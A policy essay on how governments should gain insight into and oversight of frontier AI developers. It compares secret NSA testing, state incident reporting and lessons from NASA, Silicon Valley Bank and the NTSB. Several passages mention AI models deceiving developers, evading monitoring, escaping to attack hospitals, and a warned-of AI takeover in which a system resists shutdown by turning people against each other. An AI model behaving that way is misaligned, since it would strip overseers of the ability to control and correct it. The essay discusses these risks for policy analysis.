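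The argument for the NSA is strong when the concern is cyberattacks. In a letter, Senator Ted Budd called the agency's "world-class cybersecurity expertise and resources" critical and warned that adversaries might steal American technology (Senator Budd's office, 2026). AI companies appear to value the same experience. Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are recruiting from the intelligence agencies to protect themselves from foreign spies.

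The NSA still isn't the right home for everything. It has no special knowledge of whether a model deceives its developer, or of how much research AI does on its own. It also gathers intelligence by getting into other people's systems, so it may want to use a newly found flaw before anyone fixes it. Budd himself wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together. Britain has a similar arrangement. AISI is a civilian body, but the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its hardest test network, and AISI's interim director came from GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. This gives AISI access to intelligence agency expertise while leaving it free to publish.

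### Ball's warning

Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, criticised Executive Order 14409 in a June 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He objected that the order gave most of the testing to intelligence agencies, in practice the NSA, and classified the details. He feared "a potentially very bad future where access to frontier models is gated" and officials secretly decide which abilities to restrict and how to use them.

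One of Ball's reasons was civil liberty. He said a government that alone controlled the best AI could become frightening, whoever was president. The other was that secrecy leads to poor decisions. He compared a society to a computer with many processors, in which millions of people work on a problem at once and Congress can draw on what they learn. A closed review replaces them with a handful of busy officials. He guessed that about 20 people were building the new regime and that 15 of them knew little about AI.

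Ball called the NSA's cyber specialists "quite excellent" and didn't blame the officials, who were improvising. He wanted more of the work done in public and Congress involved. So his argument counts against secret decisions and restricted access, and much less against letting NSA specialists test a model. Requiring the NSA to publish its verdicts would address much of his objection.

Ball was about to join OpenAI when he gave the interview, and by October he was its head of strategic futures, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). OpenAI would lose money if the government restricted access to its models, so his warning suits his employer. But Hickok (2026), who wanted stronger public standards for AI companies, reached a similar conclusion on civil rights grounds in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps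 in Trump's New AI Executive Order*.

Since then the intelligence agencies' role has grown. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that in October Trump chose Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force. The task force is to consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as companies, a broader group than the closed circle Ball described. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that it has 120 days to analyse AI's risks and opportunities.

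### The dangers of access

Storing a secret in more places makes it easier to steal. Governments usually protect files by keeping them on classified systems and limiting who can open them, but even the NSA has failed at this. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that researchers traced to the agency, and attackers used one of them in WannaCry, an outbreak of malicious software that disrupted British hospitals. Collecting less information is a better protection. For example, testers can run a model on the developer's own servers, so that no copy of its weights enters a government building. The testers still leave with notes on the model's weaknesses, which would also be useful to a foreign spy.

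Access can also favour one competitor over another. Officials who have seen two companies' plans could accidentally disclose one company's plans to the other, or hold the companies to different standards. Companies can exploit this by reporting each other to officials. The Brennan Center pointed out that officials acted on the apparent tip about Fable before the new testing process existed. Even an accurate tip can help a rival. The obvious safeguard is to give every developer the same tests and written reasons for any decision, but the United States has hardly tried it. Its criteria are secret, and Transformer attributes the removal of Burns partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, his former employer.

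A government might use what it learns against its political opponents. Someone with early access to a powerful model could use it to search for compromising material about critics, and officials could threaten a company whose executives support the other party. Anthropic has tried to prevent some abuses through its contracts. Ball mentioned reports that the NSA had accepted the company's ban on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans. That is encouraging, but the ban protects people only while the contract lasts, and the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic shows how an agency may react to terms it dislikes.

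Legal independence would be a stronger protection. Placing CAISI inside a technical institute was meant to keep it away from politics, but it is now closer to them. Two former officials said that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention, both of which it lacks. A law that fixed CAISI's duties would make the centre harder to sideline, but preventing another four-day tenure would require separate protection for the director.

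Officials may also come to depend on the companies they watch. AISI's leaders include former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once worked on alignment at OpenAI. Governments hire such people because few others can do the work. Waiting periods before an official can take a job at a developer would reduce the temptation to be lenient, but might put off good candidates. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, and none from CAISI. The AISI findings are mildly reassuring because they suggest that former colleagues can find fault with a developer's work, at least when the developer is willing to publish the results.

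Relying on AI companies for money and equipment makes overseers dependent in a subtler way. In August OpenAI offered $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products to public bodies that oversee governments' use of AI in national security. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), OpenAI promises that these bodies will keep control of their evidence and findings, and that the tools will work with other companies' models where feasible. The bodies oversee governments rather than OpenAI, so the conflict of interest is indirect. But an inspector who relies on OpenAI's software to examine a decision made with the help of OpenAI's model would struggle to notice a flaw that the software and the model share. Public funding would avoid the problem, as would checking a sample of the work with another company's tools.

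### Sharing New York's reports

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, September 2026) proposed that New York pass its confidential reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. Narayan was particularly concerned about models that companies run internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products. The July attack on Hugging Face came mostly from copies of an unreleased research model.

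Only three states have reporting laws, so sharing incident reports among states would help the others learn of incidents that affect them. Under the present laws, if an AI agent escaped from a company in San Francisco and attacked a hospital in Ohio, Ohio's officials might learn of the incident from the news. California could also gain, because New York's deadline for incident reports is 12 days shorter than its own. With an existing platform, the states wouldn't have to build a new one or wait for 50 legislatures to act.

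But sharing the reports makes leaks more likely. If each state office had a 1% chance of leaking a report in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of it staying secret that year would be 99% with one office and about 61% (0.99^50) with all 50. New York exempts the reports from its own public records law, but a journalist could request a copy from another state, which would need its own legal grounds for refusing. Companies might also write less if they expected 50 states to read their reports.

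How much each state needs to know depends on what it can do with the information. Ohio could warn its hospitals to watch for a certain kind of attack without knowing how the model works or which safeguard failed. New York could send every state a short alert within hours and reserve the full report for states that have staff to analyse it and a law to protect it. This would keep most of the benefit, and far fewer people would hold the secrets. The quarterly summaries of internal risks are harder to divide, because their value lies in details that a short alert would leave out.

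### What outsiders can learn from secret findings

Under Executive Order 14409, the public can learn that a review exists but not how a model performed. Hickok points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies on Congress's behalf. She also sees no way to get the criteria or results through freedom of information requests. Even some of a model's developers may lack the clearance to read the findings. She accepts that the benchmark is classified for security reasons, but drug and vehicle regulators publish their criteria and keep records that courts can examine.

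Legislators with the right clearance can ask for a secret briefing, but they have to know what to ask for, and they can't repeat what they hear to voters or use it in open debate. In August, about two months after CAISI stopped publishing, Congress began asking why. Budd had written in June that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid insecure models.

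Secrecy can hide decisions as well as test results. interstice introduced the Axios article by highlighting its report that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. If that is right, the NSA has been exercising something close to oversight, even though the White House says companies make their own decisions. Outsiders can't tell how many models this affected, which companies made them, or whether the NSA treated those companies alike.

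Publishing each year how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took, and how often officials asked for a delay or a change would answer some of these questions without helping hackers. But totals have limits. If California's annual report on incidents lists four, readers won't know whether four companies had one each or one company had all four.

Governments can publish much more than totals. AISI published detailed results from its hardest test, including errors in its own set-up, but left out instructions for carrying out an attack. CAISI had stopped publishing by then, so Americans had to rely on British results for an official measurement of what an American model could do.

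## The record of insight and oversight in other industries

Governments have been testing frontier models for only about three years, which is too short to show whether watching developers improves safety. Spaceflight, banking and transport have much longer records, and official investigators have examined some of their worst failures in detail. Inquiries usually follow disasters, so much less is known about cases where an official prevented one by raising a concern privately.

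### NASA steps back from the Space Shuttle

On 1 February 2003 the Space Shuttle Columbia broke apart 16 minutes before it was due to land, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and broken open the edge of the left wing, letting in hot gas when the Shuttle re-entered the atmosphere. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) put as much blame on NASA's organisation as on the foam. Part of the trouble dated from the mid-1990s, when NASA changed how closely it watched its contractors.

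In 1995 an advisory committee told NASA that the Shuttle had become "a mature and reliable system" and needed considerably less oversight. An independent safety panel that Congress had set up replied that calling the Shuttle mature smacked of complacency. José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton that NASA had always used two teams of engineers, its own and the contractor's, to catch each other's mistakes. He called the plan to drop this system the biggest threat to crews since the Challenger disaster of 1986.

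In October 1996, NASA signed a contract with United Space Alliance, a company that two of its main contractors had formed, and handed over much of the work of preparing and flying the Shuttle. In principle, the company would provide oversight of production and safety, while NASA kept insight through reviews and measurements. But although NASA called its new role insight, it kept the most important power in oversight, the final decision on each launch.

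NASA lost people who understood the Shuttle. Experienced engineers moved to other jobs, less experienced ones became managers, and NASA came to depend on the contractor to find and fix problems. NASA's Shuttle staff fell from 3,781 in 1993 to 1,718 in 2002, a cut of 55%, while the contractors' workforce fell by 40%. Kennedy Space Center cut its government inspections by more than 80%. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the changes made an already troubled safety system weaker and more complicated.

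The contract is not solely to blame. NASA had been cutting staff to save money since 1991, and more than half of the reduction in staff since 1993 had happened by 1996, the year it signed the contract. The investigators also described the gaps in inspection as unrelated to the accident.

The damage took years to show. A month after the contract was signed, the safety panel that had warned of complacency reviewed it and found that it had not created unacceptable risks. In 1999, after several close calls, NASA set up a team that was much more critical. The team wanted NASA's safety staff to be an independent overseer again, not simply a "safety auditor".

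NASA knew that foam had hit the Shuttle on earlier flights, and managers had got used to it because nothing terrible had happened. During Columbia's last flight, engineers who suspected serious damage asked for pictures of the wing. They had to prove that the situation was unsafe, although NASA usually required proof that it was safe. NASA told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation over a safety concern, but safety staff stayed silent, and many of their offices got most of their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check.

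A government that leaves AI testing to developers and private auditors could follow the same path. It would save money immediately, but might not notice for years that it no longer employed anyone who could tell a good test from a bad one. NASA at least began with some of the best spacecraft engineers in the world, while most governments have never had comparable expertise in AI.

### One set of rules, two spacecraft

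After the Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA reduced its role further by buying seats to the International Space Station for its astronauts from companies that owned the spacecraft. According to the NASA inspector general's audit *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, NASA awarded fixed-price contracts in 2014 to Boeing, for $4.2 billion, and SpaceX, for $2.6 billion. Each company still needed NASA's certification before it could begin regular flights with a crew.

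SpaceX won certification for its Crew Dragon capsule in 2020 and had completed 12 crewed missions by the June 2026 audit. Boeing's Starliner will not get its certificate until 2027 at the earliest.

Starliner first carried a crew on a test flight in June 2024. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) recounts how five of its thrusters failed as it approached the station, leaving it unable to move forward. Controllers got four of them working again, and the craft docked. NASA later decided to bring it back empty, and the two astronauts, who had expected to stay about eight days, came home on a Crew Dragon the following March. Another thruster failed during Starliner's return, and if the one remaining backup had failed too, any crew on board would have died.

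NASA's investigators interviewed 66 people about how the organisation had reached that point, and found three root causes:

- NASA's "hands-off approach" early in the programme had left it without enough data to accept the spacecraft.
- Boeing's engineering during the design phase was inadequate, so the thrusters ran in conditions they were not qualified for.
- The programme was so keen to have two working suppliers that it accepted more risk.

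NASA's administrator, Isaacman (2026), in *Message from Jared Isaacman*, told staff that "insight versus oversight was not applied consistently".

The agreement with Boeing had limited what NASA could learn. Zimmerman's *NASA on Starliner* quotes the investigators, who wrote that NASA's teams were "prohibited from providing feedback during key design phases" and could not insist that Boeing address any feedback they did submit. The contract did give NASA limited access to data from Boeing's flight simulator training, but NASA OIG found that the agency never used this right, so it did not fully analyse failures in the simulations.

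NASA, however, knew about the thruster problem. Tests before Starliner's first uncrewed flight in 2019 had shown that the thrusters might overheat, and some failed on that flight and again on the second, in 2022. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without solving the underlying problem. Some interviewees felt that NASA had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The journalist Joey Roulette reports that, according to the investigation, officials were also reluctant to challenge Boeing's interpretation of the data because they worried the company might leave the programme.

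Zimmerman, a historian of spaceflight, thinks NASA has drawn the wrong lesson from Starliner. SpaceX had the same freedom as Boeing and built a capsule that works, so he blames Boeing and thinks NASA should simply stop buying from bad companies. He is right that the hands-off approach can't explain Starliner's problems on its own.

But SpaceX still had to meet NASA's demands. Beneath Zimmerman's post, a reader summarised a 2019 interview in which SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, explained why Crew Dragon had missed its own target of 2017. By this account, NASA's certification requirements had led the company to replace a rocket-powered landing with parachutes. NASA had also cut the number of seats from seven to four and required safety improvements to the rocket's engines and pressure tanks. SpaceX's record is therefore evidence for giving a good company freedom in design while the government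 keeps the power to refuse approval, but it is weak evidence about insight alone.

NASA also didn't know in advance which company was the better supplier. NASA OIG found that the agency had been overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience in spaceflight. A customer can drop a bad supplier only after finding out that it is bad, and NASA found out when two astronauts were already aboard Boeing's spacecraft. Officials may make a similar mistake with AI by going easiest on the developer with the best reputation. A government also can't protect the public from an unsafe model just by buying a different one for itself.

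In the end NASA did use its authority. It refused to fly the astronauts home on Starliner, and decided that the next flight would carry only cargo. But it took 21 months to put the flight in its most severe category of mishap. According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, Isaacman now wants to move from insight back towards oversight, and is turning contractors' engineering jobs into government ones. It is too early to know whether this will make spacecraft safer, and two companies are too few to show how much the original approach was to blame.

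### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings

Wills proposes AI supervisors modeled on bank examiners, who have far more access than NASA had at Boeing and can order changes. Such powers can still fail, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank.

Silicon Valley Bank held deposits for many technology start-ups and had put much of the money into long-term bonds. Those bonds lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. In March 2023 customers learned about the losses and rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank failed within two days.

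Seven weeks after the failure, the Federal Reserve (2023), the bank's main federal supervisor, announced the results of a review of its own conduct. The review, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, reached four main conclusions. The bank's directors and managers had failed to manage its risks. Examiners had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and they had not done enough to get problems fixed when they did find them. Changes in policy had weakened supervision.

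When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, which are formal notices of problems a bank needs to fix. That was about three times as many as similar banks had, according to *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*, a news report on the reviews. The Federal Reserve began work on an enforcement action in August 2022, roughly when Altman thought regulators should have acted, but had not finished it by the following March.

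The review attributed part of the delay to a change of culture under Barr's predecessor, Randal Quarles. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. In his cover letter, quoted in bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, Barr wrote that this shift had "impeded effective supervision". He also thought the supervision had lacked "sufficient force and urgency", according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*.

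Barr had reasons to see it this way. He favoured tougher supervision than Quarles did, and the enforcement action began and stalled after he took over in July 2022. But the same thing happened at Signature Bank in New York, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. Its supervisors, who worked for a different agency, had also been slow with their reports and had failed to get its managers to fix known problems.

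A witness in testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued instead that examiners already had plenty of tools, but had begun to act somewhat like management consultants and paid too little attention to the core financial risks that caused Silicon Valley Bank to fail. On this view, tougher supervision would have produced more findings about the wrong things. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) gives the argument some support, because it recommends guidance that would make examiners assess both future risks and relevant financial indicators.

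A bank with 31 open findings may have been allowed to leave too many problems unfixed, or it may have received so many notices that nobody could tell which problem might destroy it. An AI supervisor could obscure a serious problem in the same way by sending a developer dozens of notices about paperwork and one about a model that evades monitoring, all in the same format.

Banking is in some ways easier to oversee than AI. Examiners know what usually makes banks fail, have standard ways to measure it, and usually have more time. The Federal Reserve spent seven months on an enforcement action that it never finished, while OpenAI took less than five months to get from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which is far better at hacking.

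None of this means that bank supervision usually fails. Examiners work in secret, so the public never hears about a bank that fixes a problem after a warning. Nobody outside the agencies can compare the number of failures with the number of banks examiners saved.

### Recommendations from an agency that can't give orders

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents involving American aircraft, trains, ships, road vehicles and pipelines. It can demand evidence, but it can't write safety rules, fine a company or ground an aircraft. It publishes an account of what went wrong and recommends changes to whoever can make them, often a regulator such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The Flight Safety Foundation reports that Robert Sumwalt, a former chairman, called these recommendations "our biggest tool".

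Recipients accept most of the NTSB's safety recommendations. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives a rate of 80.5% for 1988 and 82.2% for 2008, with little change in between. About ten years later, the trade magazine ISHN reported that the NTSB had issued more than 14,900 recommendations in 52 years and that recipients had acted favourably on more than 80% of them. According to an FAA fact sheet reported on by the aviation journalist Dan Pimentel, the FAA and the NTSB agree on a course of action about 80% of the time.

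These figures may overstate the NTSB's influence. The annual rates barely change, which suggests that they are running totals for the board's whole history, so a bad year would hardly affect them. Recipients can also agree on a course of action without completing it, and some would have made the change after a crash even without a recommendation. A board that wanted a high acceptance rate could avoid recommending anything expensive, although there is no sign that the NTSB does this.

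The recommendations that recipients resist may matter more than the average. For years the NTSB wanted the FAA to require small charter and commuter airlines to run formal systems for managing safety risks. When Pimentel wrote, the FAA offered them only a voluntary programme and was studying whether a requirement was feasible. In 2024 the FAA issued a rule requiring these systems, but the NTSB had no way to make it act sooner.

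The recommendations are persuasive partly because of the quality of the work. The board adopted 1,436 investigative reports in 2025 and issued 131 new recommendations, according to the NTSB's *2025 Annual Report to Congress*, so at least nine in ten reports led to none. Recipients can read the evidence behind each recommendation. The board is also easier to believe when it blames a regulator, because it has no rules of its own to defend and no airline to run.

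The law makes the board's recommendations hard to ignore. The transportation secretary must respond in writing within 90 days to each recommendation the board makes to the department, and give reasons for refusing any. The board must tell Congress every year how recipients have responded, under the statute reproduced in Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019). An official who refuses a recommendation knows that the refusal will be on the record if a similar accident happens.

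In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington as the airliner approached Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. By March the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had found more than 15,000 close encounters between airliners and helicopters near the airport since October 2021. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had access to records of these encounters and the power to close the helicopter route, but had left it open. When the NTSB urgently recommended keeping helicopters off the route while airliners were using the runway the airliner had been approaching, the FAA agreed within days.

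After the crash, the NTSB had no more authority than before and the near misses were already on file, but 67 people had died and the NTSB, an independent agency, was telling the public what the records contained. An AI version of the NTSB would also do much of its work after an accident. Investigating afterwards is a reasonable way to improve safety when accidents are small enough to learn from, but it is a poor defence against a catastrophe that might happen only once.

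The comparison has another weakness. The NTSB needs no power of its own partly because the FAA can turn its advice into a rule that binds every airline. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could decide for itself what to do about the findings, and no American regulator had the job of making other developers learn from them.

### Who has to justify themselves

The officials who failed to act had enough authority to do so. The cases differ more in who had to make an argument and in the officials' other goals.

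| Case | Could officials compel a change? | Who had to make the case? | What else did they want? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foam strikes on the Shuttle | Yes | Engineers who suspected damage | Flights on schedule for the space station | Flights continued until Columbia's accident |
| Starliner's thrusters | Yes | NASA, in the view of some people involved | Two companies able to carry crews | NASA flew a crew, then refused to bring it home in Starliner |
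| Silicon Valley Bank | Yes | Examiners | A lighter burden on banks | The bank failed before the enforcement action was ready |
| NTSB recommendations | No | Anyone at the department who refuses one | Nothing comparable, since the board neither regulates nor runs transport | Recipients accept about 80% |

NASA's rules still required someone to show that a spacecraft was safe, but in practice the burden of proof had shifted. The consequences of a delay were obvious and the danger was uncertain, so managers began asking the people who were worried to prove that the spacecraft was unsafe. The same could happen under an AI licensing law if an agency with weak tests, under an impatient president, ended up approving every model that it couldn't prove was dangerous.

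An overseer is more likely to hold back when it has a competing aim. NASA needed Boeing because it wanted a second supplier, and the risk that Boeing would leave became a reason not to press the company. The US government is in a similar position with AI developers, because it uses their models and wants them to stay ahead of China. An official with the power to stop a release would have to use that power against a company that other parts of the government depend on.

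The NTSB avoids both problems, but a government can't copy its methods everywhere, because they depend on publicity. If examiners had announced 31 problems at Silicon Valley Bank, customers might have rushed to withdraw their money sooner. Publishing a flaw in a model's safeguards carries a similar risk. An agency could still require a company to answer a confidential finding in writing, then send the finding and the answer to a congressional committee. The company would have to explain any refusal to the committee as well as the agency, although it would face less pressure than if the record were public.

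## Whether insight should come first, and whether it is enough

Most people in the debate over frontier AI want governments to see more of what developers are doing. They disagree about which powers should go with the information, and when. Some want insight alone until somebody shows that the government needs stronger powers. Others would gather information now and prepare the government to use them later. A growing number want oversight immediately.

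### Rules that come too early or too late

A government that regulates a new technology early knows little about it, so its rules may burden harmless work and miss the real danger. If it waits, it learns more, but by then companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is expensive. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma, after the British academic David Collingridge.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives examples of rules that came too early. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months after legislators passed it, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of its time. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million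 on the final training run of the underlying model.

Waiting is risky because people are bad at reacting to exponential growth. If a danger doubles every month, a government that takes six months to make rules will face a danger 64 times as large. Winter and Bullock point out that the International Energy Agency underestimated the growth of solar power for more than a decade, although the industry grew by roughly 25% a year throughout.

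### The case for insight alone

Dean Ball argued for starting with transparency in *Here's what I think we should do*, an essay from about the end of 2024 in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He wrote it before he worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He thought that nobody yet knew enough about catastrophic risk to write good controls on models. Whether a model could help someone build a weapon was a scientific question that passing a law wouldn't answer, so he thought the government's first task was to make sure that people could find out.

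Ball's law would require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and their model specifications, which describe how they want their models to behave. The documents would not need official approval "unless and until the need is demonstrated". Companies would have to keep the promises in them, and the law would protect employees who reported a breach to the federal government. The government's testing institute would write evaluations and voluntary standards but would not regulate. Ball also wanted any repeal of Biden's executive order to preserve its reporting duties, but Trump's repeal did not.

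In September 2025 Ball told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that some form of superintelligence was 80 to 90% likely within 20 years. He worries that rules are hard to undo. For example, a government might ban powerful downloadable models to keep them away from terrorists. If the greater danger turned out to be a single AI company worth $50 trillion, the ban would have removed one check on it. Ball said he didn't know whether powerful downloadable models would prove good or bad overall. He prefers measures that would help in almost any future, such as transparency requirements and whistleblower protections. He also expects industries and professions to use a central AI regulator to protect their jobs.

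Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a different argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, where they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, blocking one company's model may only delay an attack until criminals get a similar model elsewhere. A resilient hospital, one that can keep working through a cyberattack, is safer whichever model the attackers use. Kapoor and colleagues don't rule out restrictions on developers, but they criticise people who treat slowing AI down as the main way to keep society safe.

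They also think that organisations change more slowly than models, which gives society time to adapt if it knows what is coming. This makes measurement important. Kapoor and colleagues plan frequent tests of whether AI can carry out long, open-ended research. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of its research and development in August. The two findings are compatible because an AI can do much of a laboratory's daily work before it can run a whole project, so a government would want both measurements.

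Insight also appeals to people whose main aim is for America to stay ahead. In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, the law scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) propose that the government use the Defense Production Act, as Biden did, to survey frontier developers every quarter about their most capable models, including those used only inside the company. Announcements would then be less likely to surprise officials, who could also judge how far ahead of other countries the United States was. Frazier and Rozenshtein also expect hospitals, businesses and the armed forces to hold off on using the most powerful models until they trust them.

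The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 ways to advance transparency in frontier AI development* suggests a way to tell the public about unreleased models without exposing trade secrets. A developer would disclose that a model had reached a major new capability, as defined in the developer's own safety plan, but not how the model reached it.

All these proposals rely on someone other than the government to act on the information. This approach works best against frequent attacks that each do limited damage, because defenders can learn from each one. It works less well if the first serious failure is also the worst.

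### Insight now, with powers prepared for later

Christoph Winter, the director of LawAI, and his colleague Charlie Bullock accept Ball's worry about premature rules but think the government should be much readier to act. They make four assumptions:

- AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and this could happen within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them.
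- A technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight.
- Building a competent regulator takes years, so a government that starts when the danger is obvious will start too late.

Their plan avoids heavy regulation for now and spends money on preparation instead. Developers would report to the government in confidence and publish what they safely could, and auditors would later check both. Employees could report dangers even if no law had been broken. Governments would hire more experts than they need now, and might keep a reserve of company specialists for emergencies. Officials could update the definition of a frontier model without waiting for legislators, which would have helped with SB 1047.

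This would place little burden on developers. Winter and Bullock estimate that the Commerce Department's abandoned reporting rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Preparing answers to the department's questions would have taken more work than sending an email, but still not much.

Winter and Bullock think governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping their options open. They argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would be worth taking, because the remaining 5% matters so much. But the same reasoning would justify almost any precaution with a small chance of preventing a catastrophe, including the strict licensing that they reject. They avoid that conclusion by giving heavy weight to lost innovation, so their case depends on that judgement as well as on how much is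 at stake.

The plan is also less specific about the later powers than about the preparation. Winter and Bullock leave out broader emergency powers because a government could abuse them. Their example is the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, in which they say officials appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish an American company over a contract. But if officials discover an urgent danger and have no power to deal with it, they will need a new law, and Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023.

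One of their suggestions, an "if-then" rule, could fill this gap. Legislators agree on a restriction in advance, and it takes effect only if a specified event occurs. Congress could decide, for example, that developers will need approval for new models once any model breaks into a hardened test network without human help. Legislators would debate the power calmly, and companies would know what to expect. But someone still has to choose the event. OpenAI's two Astra models broke into AISI's hardest network in November 2026, so a rule with that trigger would already apply. Anyone who thinks it is too early to require approval would have to choose a more demanding trigger.

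Winter and Bullock also argued in April 2026 that much more sweeping measures, such as a treaty against frontier development, had no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so even people who wanted them should support preparation in the meantime. That still seems right about a treaty, but less clearly so about narrower powers such as those in the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced three months later.

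### The case for oversight now

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, once thought insight should come first but has changed his mind. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A detailed law would probably have targeted the wrong things. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, expecting that the evidence they produced would help legislators write better rules.

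Amodei thinks the evidence now exists. Anthropic's model Mythos showed that AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure, and he expects biological risks to follow. He now wants compulsory testing by qualified outsiders for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model only on those grounds. Anthropic would have to pass the tests, but so would its competitors, and the company had reason to prefer a clear law to the informal pressure it faced in 2026.

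Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a deeper reason for urgency. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, and asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they all wanted to. At present the most powerful chips are mostly in a few large data centres, and a handful of factories make them. Governments could therefore find and monitor the computers that train frontier models. Several developments could make that impossible:

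- Chips could spread to so many places that nobody can find them all.
- Better methods could make dangerous models much cheaper to train.
- Developers could learn to train a large model across many small, unmonitored computing clusters.
- A company could train or release a model that is already dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe.

Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over four years at the slow rate, or in under 14 months at the fast one. A law that requires monitoring of only the largest computers would miss such a model.

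The last item on the list may be the hardest to reverse. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the leading downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training also produces many copies of the weights, and nobody knows how to prove that a company has deleted them all. The power to order a model's withdrawal may therefore be useless once a thief has a copy, whereas power over training could have prevented the model from being made.

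Barnett argues that governments can't wait for a clear warning because nobody knows how many hidden chips are too many, or how capable a model will be until somebody trains it. Governments may recognise the point of no return only after passing it. He therefore recommends acting early to track chips, keep their production concentrated, develop ways to monitor them and require developers to report what their models can do. He also wants talks between the United States and China.

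These proposals "do not constitute a halt on AI development", and many of them are forms of insight. Like Winter and Bullock, Barnett wants to keep a choice open, but he thinks information and staff are not enough, because the chips may spread while governments prepare. His argument supports early hardware controls more directly than it supports licensing every new model.

Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US government's testing institute, opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems would control what happens on Earth, and people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He put the risk for the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about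 10%*).

In a podcast that month, Christiano put the chance at one in three that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slowed down (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). That estimate is higher than his estimate for a takeover because an AI could have the ability without using it. Both numbers are informed judgements, since there is no past record to check them against. But Christiano knows the technology well, and he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, so he was not warning about a competitor.

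His most specific request was that companies pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. He also spoke of the need for a way to slow or stop AI, and argued for creating it in advance. A system resisting control could recruit human allies and set people against each other, as Gibbs (2026) reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. If a government tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether officials were dealing with a dangerous AI or abusing their power. A procedure that the public already knew and trusted would be harder to discredit than one that officials had improvised.

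### A toy calculation

A small calculation shows where these views differ. All the numbers are invented.

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model does 100 units of harm unless somebody takes a precaution, such as delaying its release to rebuild the safeguards. The precaution prevents all of that harm but has a downside equal to 20 units of harm.

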